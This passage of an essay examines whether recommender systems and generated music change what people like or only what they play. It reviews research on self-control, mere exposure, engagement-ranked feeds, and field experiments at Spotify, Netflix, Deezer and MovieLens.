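A simplified version shows what this does to engagement. Suppose there are a certain number of songs that Ines's reflective self wants to hear tonight, and each is worth 1 to her after subtracting the value of her time. Any song after that costs her 0.5, because she should be asleep. Once she has heard the songs she wants, there is a probability *p* after each song that her impulsive self plays another before she can decide. On average, she hears

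*p / (1 − p)*

extra songs. This is 1 if *p* is 0.5, and 9 if *p* is 0.9.

| Service | Songs she wants | Extra songs | Total songs | Value to her reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9.5 |
| Has more songs she wants | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17.5 |
| Makes it harder to stop | 10 | 9 | 19 | 5.5 |

The two improved services have identical engagement, but one nearly doubles the value of Ines's evening and the other cuts it by more than 40%. They would score equally well in an experiment that counted songs.

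Measuring her emotions wouldn't necessarily help. Each of the nine extra songs might give her chills, but together they leave her 0.5 worse off because she loses sleep. Her response to a song doesn't reflect what she would otherwise be doing.

The reflective self can also choose not to open the app. If Ines wanted only four songs tonight, the service that is hard to stop would leave her with 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, so she would do better to stay away. A company might therefore lose users by making its service too hard to stop, and would notice if it tracked how many came back over several months. This protects only people who foresee how the evening will go, because someone who always expects to stop after four songs will keep opening the app.

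### How much use is unwanted

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated how common such problems are. In their experiment, about 2,000 American smartphone users installed an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants received an optional tool that let them set daily time limits for each app. A person with perfect self-control would have no reason to use it. Over 12 weeks, the tool reduced use of these apps by about 16%. The researchers also paid some participants to use the apps less for three weeks. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, as one would expect if app use was partly a habit.

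The economists fitted a model of habits and self-control to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on the model's assumptions. People's response to the limits is more direct evidence that they want to use these apps less than they do. Most use still appears voluntary by this estimate, so the optimist can reasonably say that people usually get something they want from their feeds. But a service that learned from all of their behaviour would treat the unwanted use as a preference too.

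The experiment measured time and did not show which posts or videos people would rather have missed. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues had 806 Twitter users rate individual posts from their personalized timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and posts they would have seen in a chronological timeline. Among political posts, 62% of those in the personalized timeline expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one. The political posts in the personalized timeline also made users feel worse about their political opponents, and users did not prefer them to those in the chronological timeline.

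Across all topics, users slightly preferred the posts the algorithm had chosen, so engagement was a fair guide to what they wanted overall. It was a poor guide when content provoked anger, which is important for a system designed around emotion because anger is a strong response.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline ranked by what users said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but the researchers found that it might strengthen echo chambers by showing people less from the other side. Stated preferences have their own biases and are harder to collect. Gamba and colleagues explain that engineers came to favour behavioural data partly because it is far more plentiful and avoids the ambiguity of rating scales, where one person's four stars may be another's three.

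### When a response and its value come apart

A strong emotional response, such as anger or fear, may involve no enjoyment. Surprise can also produce sensor readings similar to those for pleasure. *Neural Mechanism of Musical Pleasure Induced by Prediction Errors* (Ueno and Shimada, 2024) analysed scalp recordings of electrical brain activity from 15 people listening to eight unfamiliar pieces of music. Fast brain rhythms at the front of the head were stronger when listeners reported more pleasure, and also when a model's estimate of the music's surprise was higher. This fits the theory that surprise helps to cause pleasure, but it also means that a headset reading those rhythms might give a high score to a song that merely startles Ines. The Chill Brain-Music Interface has a similar weakness, since it may have learned to detect familiarity.

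In other cases the enjoyment is real but the person later regrets it. Ines likes the fifteenth song of the evening, but the next morning she wishes she had gone to bed earlier. A better sensor wouldn't reveal this problem, because she did enjoy the song. Regret can also be a poor guide to what she wants. She might regret an evening of breakup ballads only because her friends would laugh at them, and a service that stopped playing them for that reason would deprive her of music that does her good.

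A third kind of mistake is to overlook works that people value even though they give little immediate pleasure or make them sad. Ines might enjoy almost none of a slow film about a dying man, yet be glad for years that she saw it. Free jazz would have scored badly during her first month of listening to it. A system that scored music from sad to happy would avoid the song from her father's funeral, while one that scored music by the strength of her response might play it every evening, when she wants to hear it perhaps once a year.

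We can learn little about such works from the laboratory studies, partly because of how researchers chose the music and participants. Ueno and Shimada define musical pleasure as a positive, highly aroused state. They exclude calmer feelings, such as the enjoyment of a sunny walk, and recruited only people sensitive to musical reward. The Montreal researchers' 2011 study excluded pieces that participants associated with particular memories. These choices were sensible for studying intense pleasure, but they selected for cases in which a strong response and a high value were likely to coincide, so the results can't show how often the two coincide in ordinary listening.

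### Measurements that would tell them apart

To distinguish these cases, a service would need several measurements of Ines's response to the same song, taken at different times. While she listens, it could record her bodily response and ask separately how much she is enjoying the song and how much she wants another one. The next day, it could ask whether she was glad to have spent her time that way, and a few months later, which songs she was glad to have heard. The table shows typical patterns.

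| Experience | Bodily response | Enjoyment at the time | Urge for more | Glad the next day | Glad months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chorus that startles her | Strong | Low | Varies | No | No |
| The fifteenth song at midnight | Strong | High | High | No | No |
| Her first free jazz album | Weak | Low | Low | Unsure | Yes |
| The song from the funeral | Strong | Mixed | Low | Yes | Yes |
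| A new song she loves | Strong | High | High | Yes | Yes |

None of the three measurements taken while Ines listens is enough to identify the songs she values. Her bodily response is strong in four of the five cases, and ranking songs by it would put the startling chorus above the jazz. Her enjoyment at the time rules out the chorus but doesn't distinguish the midnight song from the one she loves. The later questions do distinguish them, but the answers come slowly and depend on her memory.

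To detect a growing gap between wanting and liking, the service would have to track both over weeks. It could occasionally make Ines wait ten seconds for the next song to see whether she stays, then ask how much she enjoyed the song. If she became more willing to wait while her enjoyment stayed flat or fell, that would suggest craving. If both rose, she might have found music she likes more. A comparison group using the ordinary catalogue would show whether the change came from the generator.

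Asking people to choose in advance would help identify unwanted use. Each morning, Ines could choose what to hear that evening and when to stop, and the service could compare this plan with what she does at midnight. On some randomly chosen evenings it could enforce the plan, then ask her the next day whether she was glad it had. This would test the assumption that considered choices show what a person wants better than choices made in the moment. If Ines kept planning an hour of folk but was consistently happier after evenings when she ignored the plan, the plan may have expressed an ideal she doesn't really want to live by.

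The service may also drop works too early because they give little pleasure at first. If it reserved part of the queue for unfamiliar songs, as suggested earlier, it could include some with low predicted scores and ask Ines about them months later, along with songs that had high scores. She could agree to this beforehand and skip anything she couldn't bear. The service should also ask about the songs she skipped, since leaving them out would make the low-scoring songs look better than they were.

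## How exposure creates and wears out tastes

A song that Ines barely enjoys on first hearing may please her on the tenth, just because she has already heard it nine times. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. It would be the easiest way for a generator to change her taste, since the service would only have to keep playing the song. Researchers have repeatedly found the effect in experiments with music, but it is usually small, and they have rarely checked whether it lasts.

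### Zajonc's experiments

In 1967 the Associated Press reported that a student had been attending a class at Oregon State University inside a big black bag. According to the professor, the other students' hostility turned to curiosity and finally to friendship. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, used the story to introduce the hypothesis that repeatedly encountering something is enough to improve a person's attitude toward it.

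In the first experiment, 72 people learned to pronounce invented words such as "afworbu" and "nansoma". They saw each word on a card for about two seconds, heard it and repeated it, up to 25 times. Zajonc then told them that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, how good each word's meaning was. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them twice or less. The words shown most often varied from person to person, so the sound of a word couldn't explain the result.

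To test whether people liked the words only because they could now pronounce them, Zajonc repeated the experiment with made-up Chinese characters, which people looked at in silence. All but one of the characters showed the same pattern.

In both experiments, ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. On that pattern, going from one exposure to two would raise a rating about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words. Ten more encounters with a word make almost no difference to someone who has already met it a thousand times. By the same reasoning, ten more folk songs would hardly change what Ines thinks of folk, but ten plays of something she had never heard could change her opinion of it.

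### Why repetition might raise liking

Researchers disagree about why exposure changes tastes, and their explanations lead to different predictions about a generator. Zajonc thought that people are wary of anything new and relax once it has done them no harm. Others point to fluency, the ease with which the mind processes something. Repetition makes a song easier to follow, and listeners either enjoy the ease or take it as a sign that they like the song. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that a listener likes a song more as she gets used to it but also grows bored with it, so her enjoyment rises, peaks and then falls. More recently, researchers have suggested that repetition teaches people to predict what comes next, and that correct predictions are rewarding.

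Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, add the explanation that frequently repeated items stand out from the others around them. The effect would then depend on how often Ines hears a song compared with everything else in her queue, whereas under the wariness and fluency explanations it depends on how many times she hears it.

Mrkva and Van Boven compared older experiments in which people had seen some Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated these characters at 0.77 when the other characters had appeared three times, 0.20 when the others had appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when the others had appeared 243 times. Because these figures come from separate experiments, Mrkva and Van Boven then varied relative and absolute exposure within one experiment. Relative exposure increased liking, but the absolute number of exposures had no significant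 effect.

If the same is true of music, a service that played Ines only dance tracks would give none of them an advantage, but she might come to like a single dance track that it kept repeating among her folk songs.

### Whether people tire of music

The evidence for Berlyne's theory is divided. A 2017 meta-analysis by Montoya and co-authors covered 268 curves from 81 articles. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) reports that in this analysis liking generally rose and then fell with exposure, but for sounds the fitted curve had the opposite shape. The paper also cites a review of music research by Chmiel and Schubert, in which 50 of 57 studies agreed with Berlyne's curve. However, that review counted studies that had found only one side of the curve, so a steady rise and a steady fall could both count as support, and few results could have contradicted the theory.

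Differences in how people listen may explain some of the disagreement. *Liking and memory for musical stimuli as a function of exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004) reports three experiments comparing people who concentrated on the music with people who heard it incidentally. Among those who concentrated, liking for the most realistic music rose and then fell as exposure increased. With more artificial sounds, this pattern was weak or absent. Incidental listeners liked the music more the more often it had played. An average across both kinds of listening, and across everything from single tones to whole pieces, could easily hide a rise and fall that occurs only when people listen closely to real music.

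Repetition also made people who concentrated better at recognizing the music, but had little or no such effect on incidental listeners. People can therefore grow to like background music without getting much better at recognizing it. If Ines plays her queue while she cooks, she may grow fonder of a song without knowing that the service has played it many times, and so be unable to explain how she came to like it.

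In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, Madison and Schiölde (2017) asked 15 adults to listen to 40 short instrumental excerpts once a day for about four weeks. People listened wherever they chose, mostly while doing something else. Their liking kept rising for both the simplest and the most complex excerpts, with no general decline even after 28 plays. Madison and Schiölde concluded from earlier research that liking falls mainly when the music is synthetic, has a single melodic line or repeats within one session.

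But the experiment played every excerpt the same number of times, so it had no unplayed music for comparison. Some of the rise may have come from people starting to enjoy the exercise. If the result is right, a generator could delay boredom for a long time by leaving a day between plays.

### Creating liking in an unfamiliar scale

It is hard to observe a musical preference forming from nothing, because people learn the usual patterns of their culture's music early in life. *Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward* (Kathios, Sachs and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with melodies in the Bohlen-Pierce scale, which no mainstream musical culture has adopted. The paper reports nine studies with 1,185 participants.

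Most of the world's scales are built on the octave, a doubling of frequency. Western music divides the octave into 12 equal steps. The Bohlen-Pierce scale divides a tripling of frequency into 13, so the note *n* steps above a starting frequency *f* is

*f × 3<sup>n/13</sup>*

A Western scale that starts at 220 hertz reaches the octave, 440 hertz, after 12 steps. The Bohlen-Pierce scale skips the octave, going from about 433 hertz on its eighth step to 471 on its ninth. It can still produce chords that sound consonant, and the researchers gave their melodies a consistent set of chord progressions that a listener could learn.

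In the first study, 169 American adults first heard eight 20-second clarinet melodies. Over the next 22 minutes, they heard two of these melodies twice more, two of them four times, two eight times and two 16 times. The melodies in each group varied from person to person, so a melody's own appeal couldn't explain the results. People had to press a key whenever they heard a wobbling note, and the researchers excluded more than a quarter of their recruits for doing this badly.

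Participants then rated, from 1 to 6, how much they liked the eight melodies and two they had never heard. They also rated a copy of each melody that kept the rhythm but changed the last notes to avoid the chord listeners would expect from the melody. If people enjoy predicting music correctly, they should like the copies less.

They did, and the more often they had heard a melody, the more they liked it. The preference for the expected ending fits the chord experiments in the previous section, where people liked surprises only when they felt sure of what was coming. Someone who has listened to a new scale for 22 minutes is presumably unsure most of the time.

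### How large the effect was

The increase in liking was very small. Across the first four studies, with 667 people, each standard deviation increase in plays went with a 0.04 standard deviation increase in liking. Going from no plays to 16 is roughly three standard deviations, so it would raise liking by about 0.12 standard deviations. Repetition and the choice of ending together accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in liking. The effect of repetition on how familiar a melody seemed was about eight times as large as its effect on liking.

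Liking was generally still rising at 16 plays. It rose and then fell only among the third of participants who reported getting the least reward from music. Kathios and colleagues suspect that everyone's liking would eventually fall, but they did not test more plays because the session would have been too long.

The effect was small, but it held up when the researchers tested other explanations. To check whether people preferred the original endings because they were better music, in the sixth study they played the altered versions during the 22 minutes and the originals only at the end. Participants then preferred the altered versions. In another study, they stopped asking about familiarity, in case the question was prompting people to say they liked what they knew, and the effect remained. It also appeared among 156 people recruited in China. Two people who get no pleasure from music learned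 to recognize the melodies, but their liking ratings most resembled those of the group that got the least reward from music.

The sixth study also suggests that people came to like particular melodies more than the style they belonged to. This agrees with an earlier experiment by Loui and colleagues, which Kathios and colleagues describe. People who heard a few Bohlen-Pierce melodies many times came to prefer them. People who heard many different melodies without repetition learned the rules of the scale, but their preferences did not change.

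That result matters for generated media because a service that made a new song every time might teach Ines how a style works without making her like it any more. To benefit from mere exposure, it would have to repeat songs, as radio stations do. It could keep a melody and change the arrangement, but even small changes might weaken the effect. In the first four studies, repetition increased liking for the original melodies more than for copies that differed only in their endings.

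### Whether anyone tested how long it lasts

Kathios and colleagues collected their ratings immediately after the 22 minutes and did not test people again. Participants rated the melodies but did not choose what to hear next. The studies therefore show that exposure can create a liking, but not that the liking lasts or affects what people choose to hear.

Other experiments leave the same gap. In *Listen, Learn, Like!* (2012), Green, Bærentsen and colleagues played 13-second melodies in ordinary Western keys to 21 people, who then rated the melodies while in a brain scanner. People liked melodies they had heard 32 times significantly more than new ones, but two or eight plays made no clear difference.

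| Experiment | Most plays of one item | Time over which people listened | When the last ratings came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kathios and colleagues | 16 | 22 minutes | Straight afterwards |
| Green and colleagues | 32 | About an hour | Straight afterwards |
| Madison and Schiölde | 28 | About four weeks | At the final play |

Zajonc describes an older, longer study, published in 1924, in which Moore and Gilliland played jazz and classical records to students once a week for 25 weeks. The students came to like the classical records more, but their liking for the jazz did not change. Zajonc's logarithmic rule would explain the difference if the students already knew jazz well, but his summary doesn't report how well they knew it. For Ines, it would be more useful to know whether they still liked the classical records a year later.

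### What listeners repeat by choice

Streaming services record far more repeated listening than any laboratory could arrange. Sguerra and colleagues at the streaming service Deezer studied seven albums released on the same day in November 2021. They selected 125,000 users who had encountered at least one of the albums' 124 songs 40 times within two months, and counted a song as played if the user listened for at least 30 seconds. Interest rose, peaked at about the twelfth encounter and then declined. Interest in 30 classic rock albums, which most users probably already knew, only declined.

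This looks like Berlyne's curve, but the rise was slight. The equation that Sguerra and colleagues fitted implies a 79% chance that a user would play a song at the second encounter, just under 80% at the twelfth and about 75% at the fortieth. They note that the equation doesn't match the data perfectly, so the true rise may be somewhat steeper.

The more serious problem is that users chose what to repeat. Suppose 100 people try a new song, each with a 60% chance of playing it to the end. Over the next week, half of them warm to it because their friends love it, and their chance rises to 80%. The other half lose interest, and their chance falls to 40%. Repetition caused neither change, and the average is still 60%. But the first half go on to play the song 40 times and the second half only six. An analyst who looked only at the frequent listeners would see interest growing with repeated plays.

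Something similar may have happened at Deezer. In *Ex2Vec*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023) studied songs released in August 2022 and grouped listeners by how many times they encountered each song in total. In every group, listeners had about a 62% chance of hearing most of the song at the first encounter. Among people with at least 17 encounters, interest rose and then fell, and it peaked higher in groups with more encounters. Among people with 5 to 16, it only declined. Repetition may have increased the frequent listeners' interest, or they may have repeated the songs because their interest was already growing.

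The later decline is also hard to interpret. By a listener's fortieth play, the excitement of the album's release weeks earlier has passed and other albums have come out. Deezer could separate the effect of repetition from these other possible causes by randomly assigning new songs to return three or 12 times in a listener's queue, then recording some weeks later which of them she plays unprompted.

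### When people already like or dislike something

Repetition seems to increase liking most for things people feel neutral about. *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 40 people smelled the same set of pens in six sessions on different days. They came to find lilac and shampoo more pleasant, but their ratings did not improve for the two foul smells, cheese and faeces, or for strawberry, which they had liked most from the start.

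Ratings rose most for a pen with no smell. Delplanque and colleagues take this as a sign that exposure works best on neutral things. It might equally mean that people gave higher ratings as they got used to the task, since that pen had no smell for them to grow fond of.

Results for faces and voices are mixed. In *The effects of exposure to attractive and unattractive infant faces*, people's liking for the unattractive faces fell over 25 viewings. *The uncanny valley of familiarly unfamiliar voices* reports difficulty replicating the mere exposure effect with recorded voices in two studies of 238 and 88 students. Mrkva and Van Boven's theory offers one reason why repetition increases liking less for things people dislike. If repetition makes an item stand out, it should make opinions of it both more favourable and more extreme, and these two effects oppose each other when the item is disliked.

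In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, Belke, Leder and Carbon (2015) showed people portraits that were either easy to take in or more challenging. People came to prefer the challenging portraits when they had to evaluate them repeatedly, but not when they only saw them repeatedly. Belke and colleagues argue that viewers have to work out what such a picture means before they can enjoy it.

If music works the same way, playing free jazz in the background would do little to help Ines like it, however often she heard it. She might come to like it more if the service asked her what she thought of each piece. That would also involve her more in the change, which should reassure anyone who worries about her autonomy.

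### Musical taste over a lifetime

There is much less evidence on when people's tastes form. Sguerra and colleagues divided the Deezer users into three age groups and found that those aged 21 or under were less likely than older users to stay with a new song at first. Their interest rose more steeply with repetition and later fell faster. The researchers relate this to earlier findings that musical preferences become more stable with age and that older people explore less.

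The comparison reveals little about a whole lifetime. The oldest group starts at 28, and the data cover only two months, so they can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. The groups may also have listened to different albums, which ranged from French rap to international pop.

The logarithmic rule gives one reason why tastes might settle. Another 100 hours with a style doubles the experience of a teenager who has spent 100 hours with it, but adds only 2% for someone who has spent 5,000. The rule also implies that adults should respond to a *new* style much as teenagers do, since both start from nothing. The Bohlen-Pierce studies are consistent with this, because they found new preferences in adults with an average age of about 32. If older people's tastes change less, it may be because they seldom hear anything unfamiliar. A generator that chose their songs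 could change that, provided they didn't skip the new ones.

Madison and Schiölde recruited adults partly because some adolescents use their musical preferences to identify with a group. A song that a service made for one girl alone could not help her do this, because her friends would never have heard it. Repetition might make her fonder of the song and still leave her preferring the one that everybody at school knows.

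Deezer's users were still playing albums by the Beatles and Pink Floyd decades after their release, which suggests that some tastes last a long time. But the listening records don't show whether a given user had loved *Dark Side of the Moon* since she was 15 or had discovered it the month before.

### What a generator could change by repetition

A generator could probably use exposure alone to make Ines slightly fonder of particular songs that she felt neutral or mildly positive about. This would work best if the songs came back every day or so while she was doing something else. The generator could also make her tire of a song by repeating it too often while she was listening closely. A service could do both, overplaying her folk favourites while repeating dance tracks at a comfortable pace. She might then choose more dance music, even though the service had found nothing that suited her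 better.

Exposure alone probably could not make her love music she dislikes, so it would be a poor explanation for the jazz year. Hearing an endless supply of new songs seems unlikely to create a liking for a whole style. Exposure also would not explain why full songs became tedious to her in the clip year. That would need another cause, such as lack of practice or a craving for the climaxes.

The changes of taste in earlier examples were also much larger than any in these experiments. In the example based on Knight's model, Ines's enjoyment of hip-hop tripled in 12 sessions. Small effects might add up over years, but Zajonc's rule implies that they would add up slowly. Sixteen plays are four doublings and 1,000 plays are about ten, so 1,000 plays would have only two and a half times the effect of 16. Based on the Bohlen-Pierce results, 1,000 plays would raise Ines's liking by about 0.3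 standard deviations, even if she never got bored. To change her taste much more than this, a service would have to do something besides repeat songs, such as reward her attention, teach her what to listen for or remove the alternatives.

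## What experiments show about recommenders and users' tastes

Repeated exposure in a laboratory changes liking only slightly, but besides repeating items, recommenders determine which alternatives people see, and they can do so for years. Field experiments provide strong evidence that recommenders change what people play. There is much less evidence on whether they change what people like, because few researchers have measured taste outside the platform.

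### Why more plays need not mean a new taste

Suppose dance music made up 10% of what Ines played in January and 40% in June. Her taste may have changed, but there are at least four other explanations. The service may have offered her more dance music. She may have found out that a particular singer makes good records. Dance music may have come to mind first because she had heard a dance track that morning. Or she may have fallen into the habit of starting the same dance playlist whenever she cooks.

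A change in the menu can have a large effect by itself, because

*plays = songs offered × share of them played*

If a music service offers a listener 10 dance songs a week and she plays half, she plays 5. If it offers 40 and she still plays half, she plays 20. Her plays have quadrupled, although she likes dance music no more than before.

New information is harder to separate from taste. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, describe a consumer whose tastes never change but who doesn't fully know them. Her enjoyment of a bundle of ingredients is

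*u = α + x · β + ε*

where *x* lists how much of each ingredient the bundle contains, *β* how much she really likes each one, *α* is a baseline and *ε* is chance. She estimates *β* from everything she has consumed so far, and she chooses according to her estimate.

Suppose Ines gets 3 units of enjoyment from folk singing and 1 from a dance beat, but believes she gets 2 from each. Leaving out the baseline and chance, a remix with both gives her 4, as she expected. She could hear a hundred such remixes without noticing her mistake. Della Lena and colleagues show that a seller who knew about the mistake could keep it going in this way. If Ines then hears an unaccompanied folk song, she gets 3 when she expected 2, so she revises her estimate and starts to choose more folk. Her listening history would show a move from dance to folk, even though *β* never changed.

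The model also suggests a way to tell discovery from change. Ines's choices depend on what she believes she likes, while her enjoyment of a song depends on what she really likes. If two groups of listeners choose differently but enjoy the same songs equally, they probably differ in what they know. If they differ in how much they enjoy the same songs, their tastes are more likely to differ.

### What people play

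*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, reports an experiment that Spotify ran in April and May 2019 on about 850,000 subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast. Spotify put a shelf of ten podcasts on their home pages. Roughly half of the subscribers saw podcasts that a neural network had picked for them, based mainly on their music listening. The others saw the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. Over two weeks, the personalized shelf led to 29% more streams per user than the popular one, entirely because more people tried podcasts.

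The researchers measured the variety of each person's listening as

*variety = −Σ s ln s*

where *s* is the share of her streams in each of 13 categories. Someone who divides her streams equally between comedy and true crime scores 0.69, and someone who gives true crime nine-tenths of them scores 0.33. Among people who would have streamed a podcast with either shelf, personalization reduced variety by about 11%. It also made listeners about 6% more different from one another. A shelf of popular podcasts gives everyone much the same mixture, whereas a personalized shelf might give Ines mostly music podcasts and her neighbour mostly sport.

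People with the personalized shelf on their home page also streamed about 10% more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search, and their listening there was slightly less varied. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that personalized recommendations could affect preferences. But someone who discovers a true-crime series on the home page may later search for the next episode, so these streams could still come from the original recommendation.

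The groups' behavior after the experiment is better evidence about taste. The differences between them shrank quickly, and some disappeared. This counts against a lasting change, but the test was mild because it ran for only two weeks and the shelf disappeared as soon as someone streamed or followed any podcast. Spotify also varied how much it promoted podcasts in the following months, which makes the later comparison less clear.

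Results on variety differ between experiments. Holtz and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which a recommender left individual variety unchanged or increased it while making people's purchases more alike. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) also finds that results on the variety of consumption often conflict. Differences in the algorithms, products and measures could explain this. Whether variety rises or falls is in any case a poor guide to taste, since a person may play fewer kinds of podcast simply because the recommender shows her fewer.

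Netflix ran a much larger experiment in early 2025. For 60 days it gave some subscribers every improvement to its recommender and kept others on the version from before the test. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups, which together had more than 8.5 million members. The improvements moved recommendations and plays away from the most popular 5% of titles and towards moderately popular ones, but the least popular half of the catalogue hardly gained. Subscribers with the improvements watched 1.2% more distinct titles and 0.37% more hours. They played something on 0.21% more days, a gain about a twentieth the size of the loss that *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimated Netflix would see if it returned to matrix factorization.

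Aridor, Chou and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which nobody's taste changes. Like the earlier Netflix model, it adds a bonus to the value of a recommended title. When the recommender can't predict which title a viewer likes best, it recommends a hit. Suppose a hit is worth −1 to her compared with doing something else, a smaller film is worth −0.2, and the bonus is 0.5. If Netflix recommends the hit, its value rises only to −0.5, and she watches nothing. If a better recommender recommends the smaller film, its value rises to 0.3, and she watches it.

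The experiment shows that a large platform can shift viewing towards different titles without any change in taste, so the shift isn't evidence that tastes changed. It doesn't prove that tastes stayed fixed either, because both groups had personalized recommendations throughout and Netflix didn't test what they would choose elsewhere. The effects on engagement were stable or growing over the 60 days, but Netflix was releasing further improvements meanwhile, so growth wouldn't show that viewers were changing.

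People seemed to find more titles they liked. They gave 0.57% more positive ratings and watched a substantial part of 1.3% more titles. The average title they played was about as good a match as before, or very slightly worse, perhaps because their extra viewing included films they would otherwise have skipped.

### When the system has changed and the user has not

Spotify chose the podcasts on both shelves from data it had collected before the experiment, and didn't update them. The short-video platform that tried to get its users to go to bed had a recommender that kept learning, and there the effects lasted, with late-night use still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

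The campaign was small. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded reminders, and the platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until a user had received one. Each user got at most one boosted video, on a platform that serves the average user about 400 videos a day. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. One short video seems unlikely to have changed someone's taste for two months, which favours the view of Luo and colleagues that the recommender had changed instead.

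To test this, they divided plays into the number of videos the system served and the share of those that users watched. After the campaign, the system served more videos from categories that tended to appear in the same feeds as celebrity videos, and fewer from many unrelated categories. Users also became a little more likely to watch the videos they were served, but this rise was spread across almost all categories and didn't follow the same pattern. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, the rise should have been concentrated in celebrity videos and similar material.

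Over those eight weeks, the treatment group received 2.1% more celebrity videos than the control group and watched 3.3% more. About two-thirds of the increase in viewing therefore came from a larger supply. The rest came from users watching a larger share of what they received, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the recommender choosing better videos within each category. They can't entirely rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the platform as a whole, but viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, did not change.

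Showing users more celebrity videos doesn't rule out a change in their tastes either, because the recommender would also have sent more of these videos to viewers who had grown fonder of celebrities. The platform could have tested whether the recommender or the users had changed by deleting everything the recommender had learned during the campaign about a random half of the treatment group. If late-night use in that half had then fallen to the control group's level, the lasting change would have been in the recommender, whereas if it had stayed high, the users would have changed.

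The same problem would arise with a generator. Suppose Ines wants dance music for a month, perhaps because she is training for a race, and the generator learns to make it well. A year later she may still play a lot of it because the generator now makes better dance music than folk. Her listening history would look like a lasting change of taste, even though it reflected a change in the model.

### What people expect and how they rate it

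MovieLens is a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't show them, so users watch them elsewhere and return to rate them. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, used the site to separate two roles of recommendations, getting people to consider a film and indicating that they would probably like it.

For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them in threes with nearly equal predicted ratings. They then randomly assigned one film from each group to a control set, one to a set they would only ask about, and one to a set the site could recommend. When a user visited, the researchers surveyed her about ten films, showing her their titles and posters and asking what rating she expected to give each and how sure she was. This made her consider the films without suggesting that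 they were good. The study ran for about six months, and the researchers analysed data from 1,006 users.

On the stricter of two measures, people watched about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of those in the survey-only set and 3.2% of those in the recommendation set. These figures cover only the groups of three films in which the researchers had asked about or recommended a film. Considering a film made little difference, but a recommendation more than doubled the chance of watching it. Recommendations also led people to look for more information, raising the chance that a user would open a film's page by 4.5 percentage points from a baseline of 1.2%.

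Beliefs changed much less than viewing did. On average, recommending a film didn't make people surer of how much they would like it, or bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. Among people who had been least certain, it did bring the expected rating closer, by about 0.05 stars on a five-star scale. The true effects may be larger, because the researchers could measure changes in belief only for films that people still hadn't watched, and people strongly persuaded by a recommendation would often have seen the film already.

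Watching a film also made people surer about similar films. One recommendation could therefore affect a series of later choices by teaching the viewer what a kind of film is like. This would be almost impossible to distinguish from a new taste using only the viewer's history. The experiment can't show whether tastes changed as well, because the site recommended films it already predicted each user would like.

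Ratings that people give after experiencing something measure enjoyment more closely, but a recommender can influence those ratings too. In laboratory experiments that Gediminas Adomavicius and co-authors published in 2013, people saw a predicted rating for a television show or a joke and then gave their own. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the predictions at random, and people's own ratings moved in the same direction.

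The participants may have used the displayed number as a starting point when choosing their own, or a high prediction may have made the joke seem funnier. Either way, the effect concerns one rating of one item and doesn't show that anyone would enjoy a different kind of joke the following week. But a service could use the same effect to raise Ines's rating of a song by telling her it was a "97% match", without making a better song. It could also train its model on that rating.

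### What people come to like

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, came closer to testing musical taste. They recruited 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal who listened to music for more than an hour a day but weren't especially familiar with electronic music. The participants listened as usual for four weeks, then heard a three-minute mix of electronic music every weekday for the next four. One group heard 20 genres, and the other heard only trance. The researchers questioned everyone again four weeks after the mixes stopped.

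The researchers measured openness by asking participants whether they would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week and every day, with one point for each "yes". In the group that heard many genres, 12 of 45 people scored two or less at the start and 6 of 42 at the end. In the trance group, the number fell from 12 of 49 to 8 of 44.

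These changes are in the direction one would expect if exposure had created a taste, and they were still present a month after the mixes stopped. But every participant heard electronic music, so the study can't show how the scores would have changed without it. Participants answered the same questionnaire six times and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A few people account for the whole difference between the groups, and a study with groups this small can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. That minimum is five times the effect of 16 plays in the Bohlen-Pierce experiments.

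The researchers also used a timed word-sorting task to measure automatic associations with electronic music. More people had nearly neutral scores at the end than at the start. Porcaro and colleagues suggest that the recommendations helped people let go of both positive and negative associations, and they relate each person's change to their starting score. That comparison is hard to interpret because people with extreme scores on an imprecise test are likely to get less extreme ones next time, even if they haven't changed.

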